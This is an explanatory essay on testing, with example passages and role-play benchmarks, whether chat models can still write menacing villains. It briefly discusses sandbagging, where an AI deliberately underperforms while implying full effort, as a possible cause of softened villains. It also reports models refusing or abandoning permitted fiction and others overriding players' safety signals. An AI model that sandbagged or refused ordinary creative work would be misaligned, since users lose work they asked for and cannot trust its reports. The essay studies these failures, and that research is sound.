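# Using example passages to test whether chat models can still write convincing villains

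## Background: assistants, examples in the prompt, and the question of lost skill

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers written requests. Many of those requests are for fiction, including draft chapters, game dialogue and bedtime stories, and these often need a villain. Models have a reputation for writing villains badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Good to be Bad* that models play villains less faithfully than heroes. Some villains written by models shout a lot without being frightening, and others turn out to be fairly decent people by the end.

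The cause matters to anyone who wants a better villain. A different request may be enough to bring out the skill if the model still has it, but if training has removed it, rewording the request won't help much and the writer needs another model. One easy way to investigate is to paste a few finished passages with convincing antagonists into the request and see whether the next villain improves. Such a passage is called an example passage, or exemplar. The method is a kind of elicitation, which means any way of getting a model to show an ability that it does not show by default.

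### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next after the opening of a document, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The documents include web pages, code, news and books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training data of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. About 16 percent of the text came from two collections of books. That is some 48 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly the length of 350,000 novels, counting repeats, though some of it may have been nonfiction.

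Predicting the text of a novel takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a small example completed by a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. In the finished text, David writes her a lukewarm reference and her chances fade. To continue a story like this, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The example suggests that a model can write a plausible, if very minor, villain before any assistant training.

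The novels in a model's pretraining data contain a great many poisoners, swindlers and wicked guardians. Some are the work of very good writers, but many are badly written, since most fiction is not by the best writers. A pretrained model can therefore produce a wide range of antagonists, and something has to determine which kind it writes.

Post-training, the second phase, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The usual order, laid out in *Value Drifts* (2025), begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Preference optimization follows. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and a learning algorithm then adjusts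 the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the qualities developers aim for include helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style.

A blackmailer is neither harmless nor honest, but the same weights produce both the assistant's own voice and the voices of its characters. Training that makes threats and deceit less likely in the assistant's voice could therefore make them less likely in its characters' voices, even if nobody intended that. It could also weaken abilities that the training never exercises. To limit such losses, some developers mix pretraining updates into preference training, as *Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

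Marks and colleagues give a more hopeful account, in which pretraining teaches the model many characters and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, while the others remain available. If that is right, the model can still write convincing villains and needs only the right cue. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and a test of whether the model still has this ability should not assume that it does.

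At least one developer, Anthropic, does not want its models to write weak villains. *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of how its Claude models should behave, lists refusing to engage with fiction and quietly delivering a watered-down version of a task as failings in an assistant. It also does not count playing a role as lying. It calls for Claude's own values to stay stable during creative writing, but a novelist with stable values can write a murderer, and Anthropic makes much the same comparison. If Claude does write weak villains, this is therefore more likely a side effect of training than a policy.

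### Three reasons for a weak villain

Suppose a writer asks for this scene. Mr Pruett, a retired pharmacist, has invited Dr Renshaw, a surgeon, to dinner. Nine years ago she operated after drinking, and the patient died. Pruett can prove it and wants two thousand pounds a month to keep quiet. He must be courteous throughout the meal and never state a threat.

In a good version he might ask her to carve, and admire how steady her hands are.

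That remark has menace, the reader's sense that a character is dangerous. Here the menace comes from restraint, though it can also come from violence. The scene also needs moral divergence, the distance between a character's values and reasoning and those the assistant normally expresses. Pruett might sincerely believe that he has looked after Dr Renshaw's secret for nine years, at some trouble to himself, and that a monthly sum is fair payment for keeping it. He would be hurt to hear this called blackmail. Dark prose (fiction that renders cruelty, deceit or threat from close up and makes it believable) often has both qualities, but either can occur without the other. A reader can be terrified of an avenger while sharing all of the avenger's values, or merely amused by a swindler who has no conscience.

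Now suppose the scene comes back weak. There are three reasons why it might.

The model may refuse to write about coercion, and perhaps offer a scene in which two old friends resolve a disagreement over dinner. The response then contains no villain to judge.

Or the model may comply but soften the character. Pruett's voice shakes after he mentions the dead patient. His wife is in a care home, and the fees are very high. By dessert he has pushed the evidence across the table and asked Dr Renshaw to forgive him. The sentences may be excellent, but this is still softening because the model could have written the colder Pruett and its training made this version more likely.

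The third possibility is inability, meaning the model cannot write a better Pruett. Its Pruett bangs the table during the soup, calls his guest a murderer and reads out his evidence item by item. Or he makes polite remarks that carry no threat, because nothing in the model connects the politeness to the danger.

A refusal is usually easy to see. Softening and inability are much harder to tell apart, because either can produce the same page. The shouting Pruett could come from softening: if training discouraged deceit more than anger, anger may be the only kind of hostility the model still writes easily. The weeping Pruett could come from inability, if the model cannot keep a character cold for four pages and falls back on a stock ending. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about a character who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong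 or may have believed it too, and the line reads the same in both cases.

Softening in this sense need not be deliberate. A softened villain might be a case of what Anthropic calls sandbagging, in which an assistant deliberately gives a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. It might equally result from weights that make a gentle continuation more probable than a cruel one. Either way, softening differs from inability in what the model would write under other conditions, so telling them apart requires changing the conditions, not rereading the weak scene more closely.

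### Examples in the prompt

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to write, which can include examples. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model writes, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, so the user can influence the output only through the prompt. In-context learning is a change in the model's output caused by examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

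Each example is a shot. Brown and colleagues illustrate the idea with translation. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction to translate English into French and the word "cheese". A one-shot prompt adds one English word with its French equivalent, and a few-shot prompt adds several. For villains, a two-shot prompt could look like this (real passages would run to several hundred words each):

> Here are two passages by other writers.
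>
> **Passage 1.** Mrs Tarrant had ironed his shirts. She had also found the letter in the pocket of the blue one, she said, and posted it for him, with a line of her own at the bottom. "You had forgotten to tell your sister how happy you are here."
>
> **Passage 2.** The inspector gave the boy back his pencil. "Your father draws a beautiful map. Did he teach you?" The boy said no, he only watched. "That is the best way to learn," said the inspector, and he wrote down the word *watched*.
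>
> **Task.** Write a dinner scene in which a retired pharmacist blackmails a surgeon. The pharmacist stays courteous throughout.

Without the two passages, the prompt would be zero-shot. Both passages use the same device, a kindly remark that lets the victim see how much power the speaker has. The prompt doesn't mention this device, and neither passage includes a dinner, a doctor or a demand for money.

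Researchers usually write an *n*-shot prompt as (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁, a list of example pairs followed by a new query. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses this form and also requires that a fixed rule turn every x into its correct y. Fiction fits this scheme loosely. The x would be a brief and the y a finished passage, but the prompt above leaves out the first two briefs. More importantly, no rule determines a single correct dinner scene, so a judge has to decide whether the new villain is any good, whereas a computer can check a translated word against a list.

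The number of examples depends on how much text the model can take in at once. GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens, which Brown and colleagues typically filled with 10 to 100 short examples. A 400-word villain passage takes up about 530 tokens, so GPT-3 could have held three of them and a brief answer. *Structured Prompting* (2022) presented a way to reach 1,000 examples, and some current models can take in several novels at once. As the limits have grown, usage has shifted, and "few-shot" now tends to mean a handful of examples and "many-shot" anything from dozens to thousands.

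Before post-training became the usual method, developers could make a rough assistant from a base model by prompting alone. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, after which the model continued in the same manner. The villain test instead starts with an assistant and uses examples to get back to a character unlike it.

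### What an improved villain would show

The same weights write the scene with and without the example passages. Because a language model continues patterns, a document that already contains two cold, controlled antagonists will probably contain a third. If the model can write such a character and post-training has only made the gentle version more likely, the passages should make the colder version more likely again. If the model cannot write him, Pruett will still bang the table with the passages in the prompt. Improvement would therefore point to unwillingness (a loose word for a learned tendency to refuse or soften), and no improvement would point to inability.

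Some of the improvement from example passages may come from making the request clearer. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases because a request without examples can be vague. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres, for instance, may not know which columns to include. Similarly, "a courteous blackmailer" could belong in a thriller or a farce, and the passages show which is meant. This complication is fairly harmless, because the model would have had the skill all along and lacked only a clear description of the job.

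The serious complication is that the passages demonstrate the skill being tested, so a convincing Pruett doesn't by itself show whether the model has kept that skill. It could come from a retained skill, an ability that is still in the model's weights and that the examples only bring into use. Or it could be imitation, success that depends on material the examples supply, whether that is their wording or a technique the model learned from them on the spot.

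Copied wording is easier to catch than borrowed technique. If Pruett posts Dr Renshaw's letters with a line of his own at the bottom, the model copied that from Mrs Tarrant's passage. If he admires Dr Renshaw's steady hands, the remark is new but the device is the one both passages use, and the model may have picked it up from them or may have had it since pretraining. A stronger sign of retained skill would be a kind of menace that the passages lack. For example, Pruett might silently keep refilling the glass of a woman he knows has given up drink.

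Brown and colleagues left the general form of this question open for GPT-3. Few-shot examples might teach the model a new task or only identify one it learned in training, and Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a handful of word pairs cannot teach French. Using a made-up word that the prompt has just defined is probably new learning. As *The Prompt Report* (2024) also points out, the term "in-context learning" does not specify which is happening.

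A villain probably falls somewhere in between. Two short passages cannot teach a model what surgeons fear, how people talk at dinner or what a dead patient does to a career. All of that must already be in the weights, even if the model imitates the passages closely. The passages could supply something much narrower, perhaps only the habit of leaving the threat unspoken. But that habit may be exactly what the zero-shot scene lacked, so the large contribution of the weights does not settle whether the model already had the skill.

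A failed test also doesn't prove that the model has lost the skill. The passages might trigger a refusal because they are full of unpleasant people. More examples also tend to have a stronger effect, so a model that still writes a weeping Pruett after two passages might write a cold one after twenty.

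## Measuring the shortfall before any examples are given

If adding two example passages to the prompt improves Pruett, the size of the improvement depends on how badly the model wrote him without them. So the test starts with a baseline measurement of the model's writing without examples. The most detailed baselines for villains come from role-play, where a model speaks and acts as a character in a scene. That is a narrower job than writing the whole scene, but many of the same things can go wrong.

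### Eight hundred characters on four moral levels

Yi and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) called Moral RolePlay. It draws on CoSER, a large collection of characters and scenes from novels. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each character with traits from a list of 77 and assigned the character to one of four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, and Level 2 is for people who are flawed but good. Level 3 is for egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Level 4 is for villains, who set out to hurt people or cause chaos. Villains made up only 2.6 percent of the 54,591 portrayals in the full dataset, so Yi and colleagues drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

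Each model received a profile of the character, a description of the scene and an instruction that began "You are an expert actor". The actor framing was meant to separate bad acting from refusal, since a model has less reason to decline a task it treats as a performance. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no example passages, so these results are the kind of baseline required for the villain test.

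A second language model then judged the performance for character fidelity, meaning how well the character's words, acts and thoughts match the assigned traits. The judge listed every inconsistency and gave each one a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. Suppose a model plays Pruett for six turns and makes two mistakes. He raises his voice (severity 3) and he mentions the dead patient too early (severity 2). Then D is 5, Dₘ is 3 and T is 6:

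S = 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1

The last term compensates for longer performances having more room for mistakes, but it has some odd effects. A flawless six-turn performance scores 5.9, and four extra turns add 0.6, exactly offsetting one mistake of severity 1. The term doesn't help villains who say very little, as many frightening ones do.

Averages for the 18 models are in the first row below. The other rows come from two checks on subsets of the models.

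| Mean character fidelity | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Prompt worded "You are the character of…" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Prompt worded "You are playing the role of…" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| Reasoning off | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Reasoning on | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Villains score 0.59 below paragons. Each point of severity lowers the score by at least 0.5, so the gap amounts to roughly one extra minor mistake per character, if the characters speak equally often. This is a real shortfall, but far from an inability to play villains.

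Most of the drop in fidelity comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, where it falls by 0.43. It falls by only another 0.09 between the egoists and the villains. An egoist may never threaten anyone, but he will use other people to get what he wants for himself, and that seems to be enough to make the models portray him less faithfully. In the terms used for Pruett, moral divergence appears to lower fidelity before menace does. It may be easier for a model to write Pruett threatening Dr Renshaw than to write him sincerely believing that two thousand pounds a month is a fair price.

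The lower rows of the table show the results of two easy remedies, neither of which worked. Switching between what Yi and colleagues called first-person and third-person prompts moved no average by more than 0.06. Seven of the models could also write out their reasoning before answering, and turning this on made the villains slightly worse, at 2.57 instead of 2.59. These null results are useful for the example test because they suggest that changing the prompt doesn't by itself improve a villain. However, these were only two changes, and Yi and colleagues note that a wider search of prompts might find one that helps.

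### Shouting in place of scheming

An average score doesn't show what a bad villain looks like. A longer, earlier version of the paper by Yi and colleagues follows one scene closely. Maeve, a manipulative and deceitful fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and strategic demon king. In the novel, she changes her shape as she tries to seduce him, and he turns her down because she is his brother's wife.

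Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, turned this into a shouting match. Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he threatened to send her back in pieces. The judge deducted 5 points because Maeve revealed the location of a key without getting anything in return, and 3 for her snarling. Erawan lost 4 for revealing a family secret and 4 for shoving and grabbing. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score overall, had Maeve smile and probe for weaknesses while Erawan parried. Each character lost only 4 points. If every character spoke ten times, the formula would give Claude's Maeve 2.0 and its Erawan 2.1, while both of GLM's characters would get 4.1.

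Claude's characters, like the version of Pruett who bangs the table during the soup, were hostile but had stopped trying to get anything. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. That would explain the scene, but they did not test it.

The scores for individual traits give the idea limited support. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) villains fared worse than cruel ones (3.33). But the 23 loyal villains fared worse still, at 3.74, and safety training is unlikely to discourage loyalty. Each character has several traits, so a high penalty may have little to do with any particular one.

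The results for individual villains are just as mixed. Francis Begbie of *Trainspotting*, who is violent and impulsive, had a low penalty of 1.29, as one would expect if models write open aggression well. John Beecham of *The Alienist* had the highest penalty, 3.88, but his listed traits (violent, paranoid, withdrawn, cruel and melancholy) don't include deceit.

Aggression also suits some villains. One of the benchmark's villains is Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king of *Game of Thrones*, who screams for the head of whoever threw filth at him. A model that made Joffrey subtle would play him badly. Crude aggression is a failure only when the brief calls for something else, which is a good reason to specify that Pruett stays courteous.

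The ranking of models is harder to interpret. GLM-4.6 came first for villains with 2.96 and Qwen3-Max last with 2.33. Four Claude entries finished between 10th and 16th, despite ranking near the top for general conversation, and Yi and colleagues take this as evidence that strong safety training makes models worse at portraying villains. But the four Claude scores differ by only 0.08, and Yi and colleagues don't single out the bottom two models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, for strong safety training. Models from different companies also differ in size, data and much else. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing versions of one model that were trained differently. The test would also need versions of one character that differ only in morality, to separate the effect of morality from that of other traits.

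### Changing a character's morals and little else

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, assembled profiles of 211 characters, 109 from well-known films, series and games and 102 newly invented. GPT-4o classified 106 of them as moral and 105 as immoral, and human readers agreed with its labels on 90 percent of a sample of 40. The moral and immoral profiles were about equally long and detailed.

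Five models then played the characters in two tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. In PersonaGym, a character answers single interview questions and receives marks from 1 to 5. In the CoSER test, three characters improvise a scene over 18 turns, and the judge marks how human they seem, how faithful they are to their profiles and how good the story is. Jun and colleagues counted a CoSER scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were. The models' overall CoSER averages ranged from about 22 to 40 points.

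A character's morality made a large difference to the score, but it mattered little whether the character was famous or newly invented, or whether the profile was a structured list or continuous prose. The moral–immoral gap (the difference in score between moral and immoral characters) ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 on PersonaGym and from 5.89 to 9.22 on CoSER. The 9.22, for DeepSeek-V3.2, is doubtful because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper puts that model's gap at 5.22. The next largest gap on CoSER is 8.40.

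Nearly all of the PersonaGym gap comes from toxicity control, one of the five criteria the judge scores, so the gap may not reflect bad acting at all. Qwen3-8B scored 4.87 on toxicity control for moral characters and 2.99 for immoral ones, but it scored slightly higher on persona consistency for immoral characters (4.73 against 4.61). If toxicity control means what its name suggests, a model loses points on it for making a villain talk like one. CoSER is better evidence because its gap is also large on character fidelity alone, where Qwen3-235B fell from 23.53 in moral scenes to 13.41 in immoral ones.

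To check whether the immoral characters were difficult for some reason other than their morals, Jun and colleagues had another model rewrite the profiles with the opposite morals, keeping the length, style and number of facts the same. The scores changed with the morals, even though the characters were otherwise the same. Qwen3-235B's CoSER score dropped by 22.17 points when moral characters became immoral, and rose by 3.47 when immoral characters became moral. DeepSeek-V3.2's score dropped by 19.89 and rose by 1.79.

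The lopsidedness needs some explanation. A hero rewritten as a villain scored 15.89 with Qwen3-235B, far below the 29.66 of the original villains, so rewriting probably does some damage of its own. Suppose that it costs c points in either direction, and that being immoral costs p points. Then

p + c = 22.17 and p − c = 3.47

which gives p ≈ 12.8 and c ≈ 9.4. The same sum for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives p ≈ 10.8 and c ≈ 9.1. The damage need not really be equal in both directions, so these are rough figures, but they leave a substantial effect of morality after allowing for clumsy rewriting.

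Jun and colleagues also tried changing a single entry in the profile. Giving an otherwise moral character an immoral goal lowered Qwen3-235B's CoSER score by 12.11 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 14.70, over half the effect of a full rewrite. The contradiction between a kind, gentle character and a murderous goal doesn't seem to explain the drop, because a cruel character with a benevolent goal is just as contradictory, and there the scores rose slightly, by 0.33 and 1.15.

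Jun and colleagues examined which parts of a character's profile affected scores most. Scores stayed fairly steady as more of the characters had immoral entries under personality, but fell most steeply when the immoral entries concerned motivation, especially goals and moral principles. This fits the drop in scores for the egoists. Models can give Pruett a cold manner, but they have more trouble conveying his motives.

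### Before and after preference training

Jun and colleagues' most direct evidence about the cause comes from two saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo-3.1-32B. The earlier one had finished supervised fine-tuning, and the later one had also been through preference training, by direct preference optimization. On CoSER the average moral–immoral gap widened from 4.53 points to 7.63. (The averages printed for the earlier checkpoint actually differ by 4.33, which makes the widening slightly larger.)

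In immoral scenes, preference training raised story quality from 26.66 to 39.95, but character fidelity fell from 13.44 to 7.01. In moral scenes, fidelity rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67. The average does not show this difference, and a reader who judged only the overall quality of the writing could easily have missed that the villains had become less faithful.

A third checkpoint followed further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Fidelity in immoral scenes recovered only to 7.58.

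This looks a great deal like softening, but inability would lower the zero-shot scores in the same way.

### How far to trust the scores

All of these measurements rely on language models as judges, and the judges have usually had the same kind of training that is under suspicion. GPT-4o, for example, might give nice characters higher scores. Jun and colleagues provide good evidence against this explanation. They developed a decoding method (a change to how the model picks each word) that strengthens the influence of the immoral parts of a character's profile. A judge that rewarded niceness should have given the results lower scores, but Qwen3-8B's fidelity score in immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38. A fixed preference in the judge also would not easily explain why the gap grew between two checkpoints of the same model.

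Human raters also found a gap when they scored a sample of the CoSER performances from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore whether a character's attitudes were morally desirable. Mistral-Small averaged 3.63 for moral characters and 3.39 for immoral ones, while a Qwen3 model averaged 3.19 and 2.69. Only one person rated each performance, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but both models scored lower on immoral characters.

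Model judges may also favour open cruelty over implied menace, and this bias is harder to rule out. A judge with a list of traits to look for may find cruelty more easily in an insult than in a compliment about a surgeon's steady hands, and would then give the better Pruett the lower score. The judge in the Maeve scene took points off for open rage, so model judges don't always reward open hostility, but neither paper tests whether they recognise menace that a character never states. Anyone using a model as a judge should first try it on a few restrained villains whom human readers already find frightening.

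Villains may also be harder for both people and models to write. A kind character can usually say what she means, but a manipulator says one thing and wants another, and the writer has to keep track of both for the whole scene. Yi and colleagues make a similar point about the villains in their test set, who combine many negative traits with neutral ones, such as cunning, that have to serve a malicious purpose. Jun and colleagues matched the length and detail of their profiles, but that doesn't remove this difficulty, and they accept that conflict, manipulation and harm may be harder to model however a model is trained.

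The gap that existed before preference training could reflect the difficulty of playing villains, or it could come from supervised fine-tuning, which the earlier checkpoint had already been through. Jun and colleagues did not measure a version with no assistant training, and they say that alignment need not account for all of the remaining gap. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, that preference training made the problem worse in this model. The gap in character fidelity was 2.44 points before preference training, too small to be statistically significant, and 9.66 points after it. Difficulty alone can't explain the increase, because the characters were no harder to play the second time.

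### A villain under pressure

A more recent experiment, *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), separates two failures that a fidelity score combines. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a tester feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for errors. Here the program was a chat model playing a role, and the inputs were messages from simulated users. One of the five roles was Lord Malachar the Undying, an ancient lich (an undead sorcerer) who rules as a king in a fantasy game.

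Malachar had four rules. He had to stay menacing, which ruled out sympathy, alliances and redemption. He had to stay in character and never mention that this was a game. If a player used the safeword "lantern" or showed real distress, he had to ease off at once. And he had to frighten people by implication, without graphic detail or real-world hatreds. The simulated players bargained with him, begged for mercy, tried to redeem him and asked about the game itself. GPT-5-mini judged every reply against every rule as full adherence, a partial deviation or a clear breach.

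The table gives the percentage of conversations with at least one failure.

| Failure | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost menace, partly or clearly | 17.0 | 39.9 | 73.0 |
| Lost menace, clear breach | 0.5 | 8.3 | 27.0 |
| Broke character, partly or clearly | 10.5 | 41.3 | 77.3 |
| Broke character, clear breach | 4.0 | 19.7 | 73.0 |
| Ignored a safety signal, clear breach | 58.0 | 62.4 | 3.8 |
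| Too graphic or hateful, clear breach | 19.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |

When playing a villain, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly stepped out of the fiction in 73 percent of conversations, which is close to a refusal. It also lost menace in 73 percent, but barely a third of those lapses were clear breaches. The rest were partial, such as a hedged threat or a moment of remorse, and a count of only the clear breaches would have missed them.

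Qwen3-32B hardly ever lost its menace, but it clearly overrode the player's safety signals in 58 percent of conversations. This doesn't make it better at writing villains, because a good actor stops when another actor is really hurt. A test that scored only menace would give a higher score to a model that ignored those signals than to one that stopped.

These rates come from conversations of up to eight turns with players designed to strain the rules, so they will overstate how often the models fail with an ordinary brief. GPT-5-mini and the human raters agreed about clear breaches 86.1 percent of the time for Malachar, the lowest rate of the five roles, so the judging was also less certain for him. A Malachar who only bellowed insults would pass the menace rule, because Ghate and colleagues measured whether the villain stayed hostile. Yi and colleagues' Maeve shows that a villain can stay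 hostile and still be unconvincing.

*RoleFUZZER* appeared in October 2026, but Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both date from 2025, and the models that Yi and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may have different weaknesses. The published scores show what can go wrong, but anyone testing a particular model with example passages has to measure its baseline directly.

### What to write down

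The baseline should come from many scenes, since a single portrayal of Pruett may be unusually good or bad. The tester needs to record three kinds of failure separately for each scene.

A refusal is any scene that the model declines to write, replaces with something harmless or abandons partway through to discuss the request. Softening means that Pruett shows doubt, remorse or generosity that the brief didn't ask for. The menace rule for Malachar, including its middle grade for partial lapses, is a reasonable starting point for grading softening. Crude aggression means that Pruett insults, shouts or states his threat outright when the brief calls for courtesy. It also includes giving away an advantage for nothing, as Maeve did with her key. A scene in which Pruett shouts early in the dinner and forgives everyone by the end counts as both softening and crude aggression.

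Before giving any examples, the tester should also score story quality separately, because in OLMo it rose while fidelity to immoral characters fell. The tester should record the length of each scene too if the scoring rewards extra turns. Some scenes should be about decent people, perhaps a pharmacist who finds the same evidence and wants to help the surgeon stop drinking. If example passages later improve those scenes as much as the villains' scenes, they have probably improved the writing in general and not just the villainy.

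Counting each outcome separately can reveal changes that an average would hide. Suppose a model is asked to write Pruett twenty times with no examples. It refuses 4 times, softens him 10 times, makes him crudely aggressive 4 times and gets him right twice. With two passages in the prompt, the refusals fall to 0 and the softened scenes to 4, but the crude scenes rise to 14, and there are still only 2 good ones. The passages have made the model much more likely to write a hostile man, but no better at writing a blackmailer.

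## Choosing the passages, and what passages are known to transfer

After establishing a baseline, the tester chooses which passages to put in the prompt. No published experiment seems to have given a chat model passages with convincing villains and scored the villain it wrote next. The closest evidence comes from research on style, in which a model reads samples of an author's work and writes something new in the same voice. Both tasks require the model to depart from its usual way of writing because of a few pages in the prompt, though imitating a novelist is different from writing a frightening character.

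### Twenty excerpts against trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a contest between 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each entry was a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Cormac McCarthy and Shirley Jackson. The writers and the models worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the new passage.

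Readers then compared one human entry with one AI entry, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written piece. To judge style, they also saw the author's own version of the passage and chose the entry that was closer to it. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The other 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing.

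Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 percent chance gives odds of 3. The ratio here is the odds that a reader picks the AI piece divided by the odds that a reader picks the human piece. A value of 1 means no preference, and anything lower favours the human writers. In a two-way contest this ratio looks more dramatic than the result, because every win for one side is a loss for the other. Suppose the AI pieces win 74.1 percent of the time:

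odds for AI = 0.741 ÷ 0.259 ≈ 2.86

odds for human = 0.259 ÷ 0.741 ≈ 0.35

odds ratio = 2.86 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 8.2

The AI pieces won almost three times as often as the human ones, not eight times, so the table gives the percentage of wins beside each ratio.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, 20 excerpts in the prompt | AI wins | Odds ratio, after fine-tuning | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
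| Expert readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models had the excerpts in the prompt, expert readers preferred the human-written pieces in about seven comparisons out of ten. General readers had no preference on style and mildly preferred the AI pieces for quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and the expert readers preferred the resulting AI pieces.

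The averages combine results from models that performed very differently. When judging quality, expert readers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pieces 43 percent of the time, but those of GPT-4o and Gemini only 19 percent. Testers using different models could easily reach different conclusions about how much passages help.

The two groups of readers also seem to have been judging different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed or was easy to follow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice and what a passage revealed about a character's motives, and they quoted particular lines. They also agreed with one another far more often than the general readers did.

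This matters for Pruett because an unstated threat is harder to follow than a shouted one. A reader who mainly rewards clarity may prefer the version in which Pruett names his price while eating his soup. Readers with some training in fiction are therefore safer judges of restrained menace, even if they are a poor guide to what sells.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper also reports majority votes, in which expert panels preferred the human piece in 82.7 percent of pairs for quality and 72.0 percent for style. But the writers and models are the same as in the 2025 paper, so this appears to be a further analysis of the same contest, not a replication. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may follow passages much more closely.

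### What the excerpts left in place

Pangram, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted AI pieces, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones, so prompting with twenty excerpts of human prose evidently did not remove the assistant's writing habits.

The expert readers' comments illustrate those habits. One task was to write in the style of Junot Díaz about a man whose fiancée discovers he has cheated on her with fifty women. Gemini gave the man "a suffocating blanket of remorse" and the thought that some broken things can never be fixed. An expert objected that this told readers exactly what to conclude. In another task, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email and is faintly disappointed when they are nice about it. GPT-4o ended its passage by explaining the anticlimax, and an expert complained about that too.

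The same habits would spoil the blackmail scene. Suppose Pruett admires Dr Renshaw's steady hands, and the narrator adds that the compliment hung in the air like a blade. The narrator has stated the threat that Pruett was careful to leave unspoken. A model could copy the courteous remark perfectly from an example passage and still lose the menace by explaining it in the next sentence.

In a statistical analysis, clichés accounted for only 16.4 percent of the link between a high Pangram score and the experts' dislike of a prompted piece, so deleting the worst similes from Pruett's scene would probably not have fixed it.

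One of the tasks comes close to a test of moral divergence. It called for a passage in the style of Ottessa Moshfegh, whose characters the prompt described as amoral. The narrator's friend Reva has died in the attacks of September 11, and the narrator keeps rewatching footage of a woman who jumped from one of the towers. In the summary given to the models, the narrator feels an unsettling admiration and not simply grief. Gemini's narrator "mourned her loss" and had a hole in her soul. GPT-4o's didn't cry but decided that Reva was eternal, and Claude's felt envy. The fine-tuned model's narrator said plainly that she wasn't sad. With one passage per model this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a character can drift towards ordinary decency even when 20 excerpts and an explicit description call for something else, and that some models are less prone to this than others.

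Chakrabarty and colleagues blame guardrails added in post-training for the "safe and somewhat polite" prose that GPT-4o produced when it imitated Tony Tulathimutte, who wrote the email story. They didn't test this explanation. After fine-tuning on his two books, the model became cheerfully profane, and three experts preferred its version to a human one for quality. But among all readers, most of whom weren't experts, it won only 18 percent of the style comparisons, the worst result for any of the 30 authors.

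### Why fine-tuning may have done better

Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o to write like these authors, or it may have brought out a skill that the excerpts in the prompts did not. The fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts did, enough to teach a model a great deal about how an author writes.

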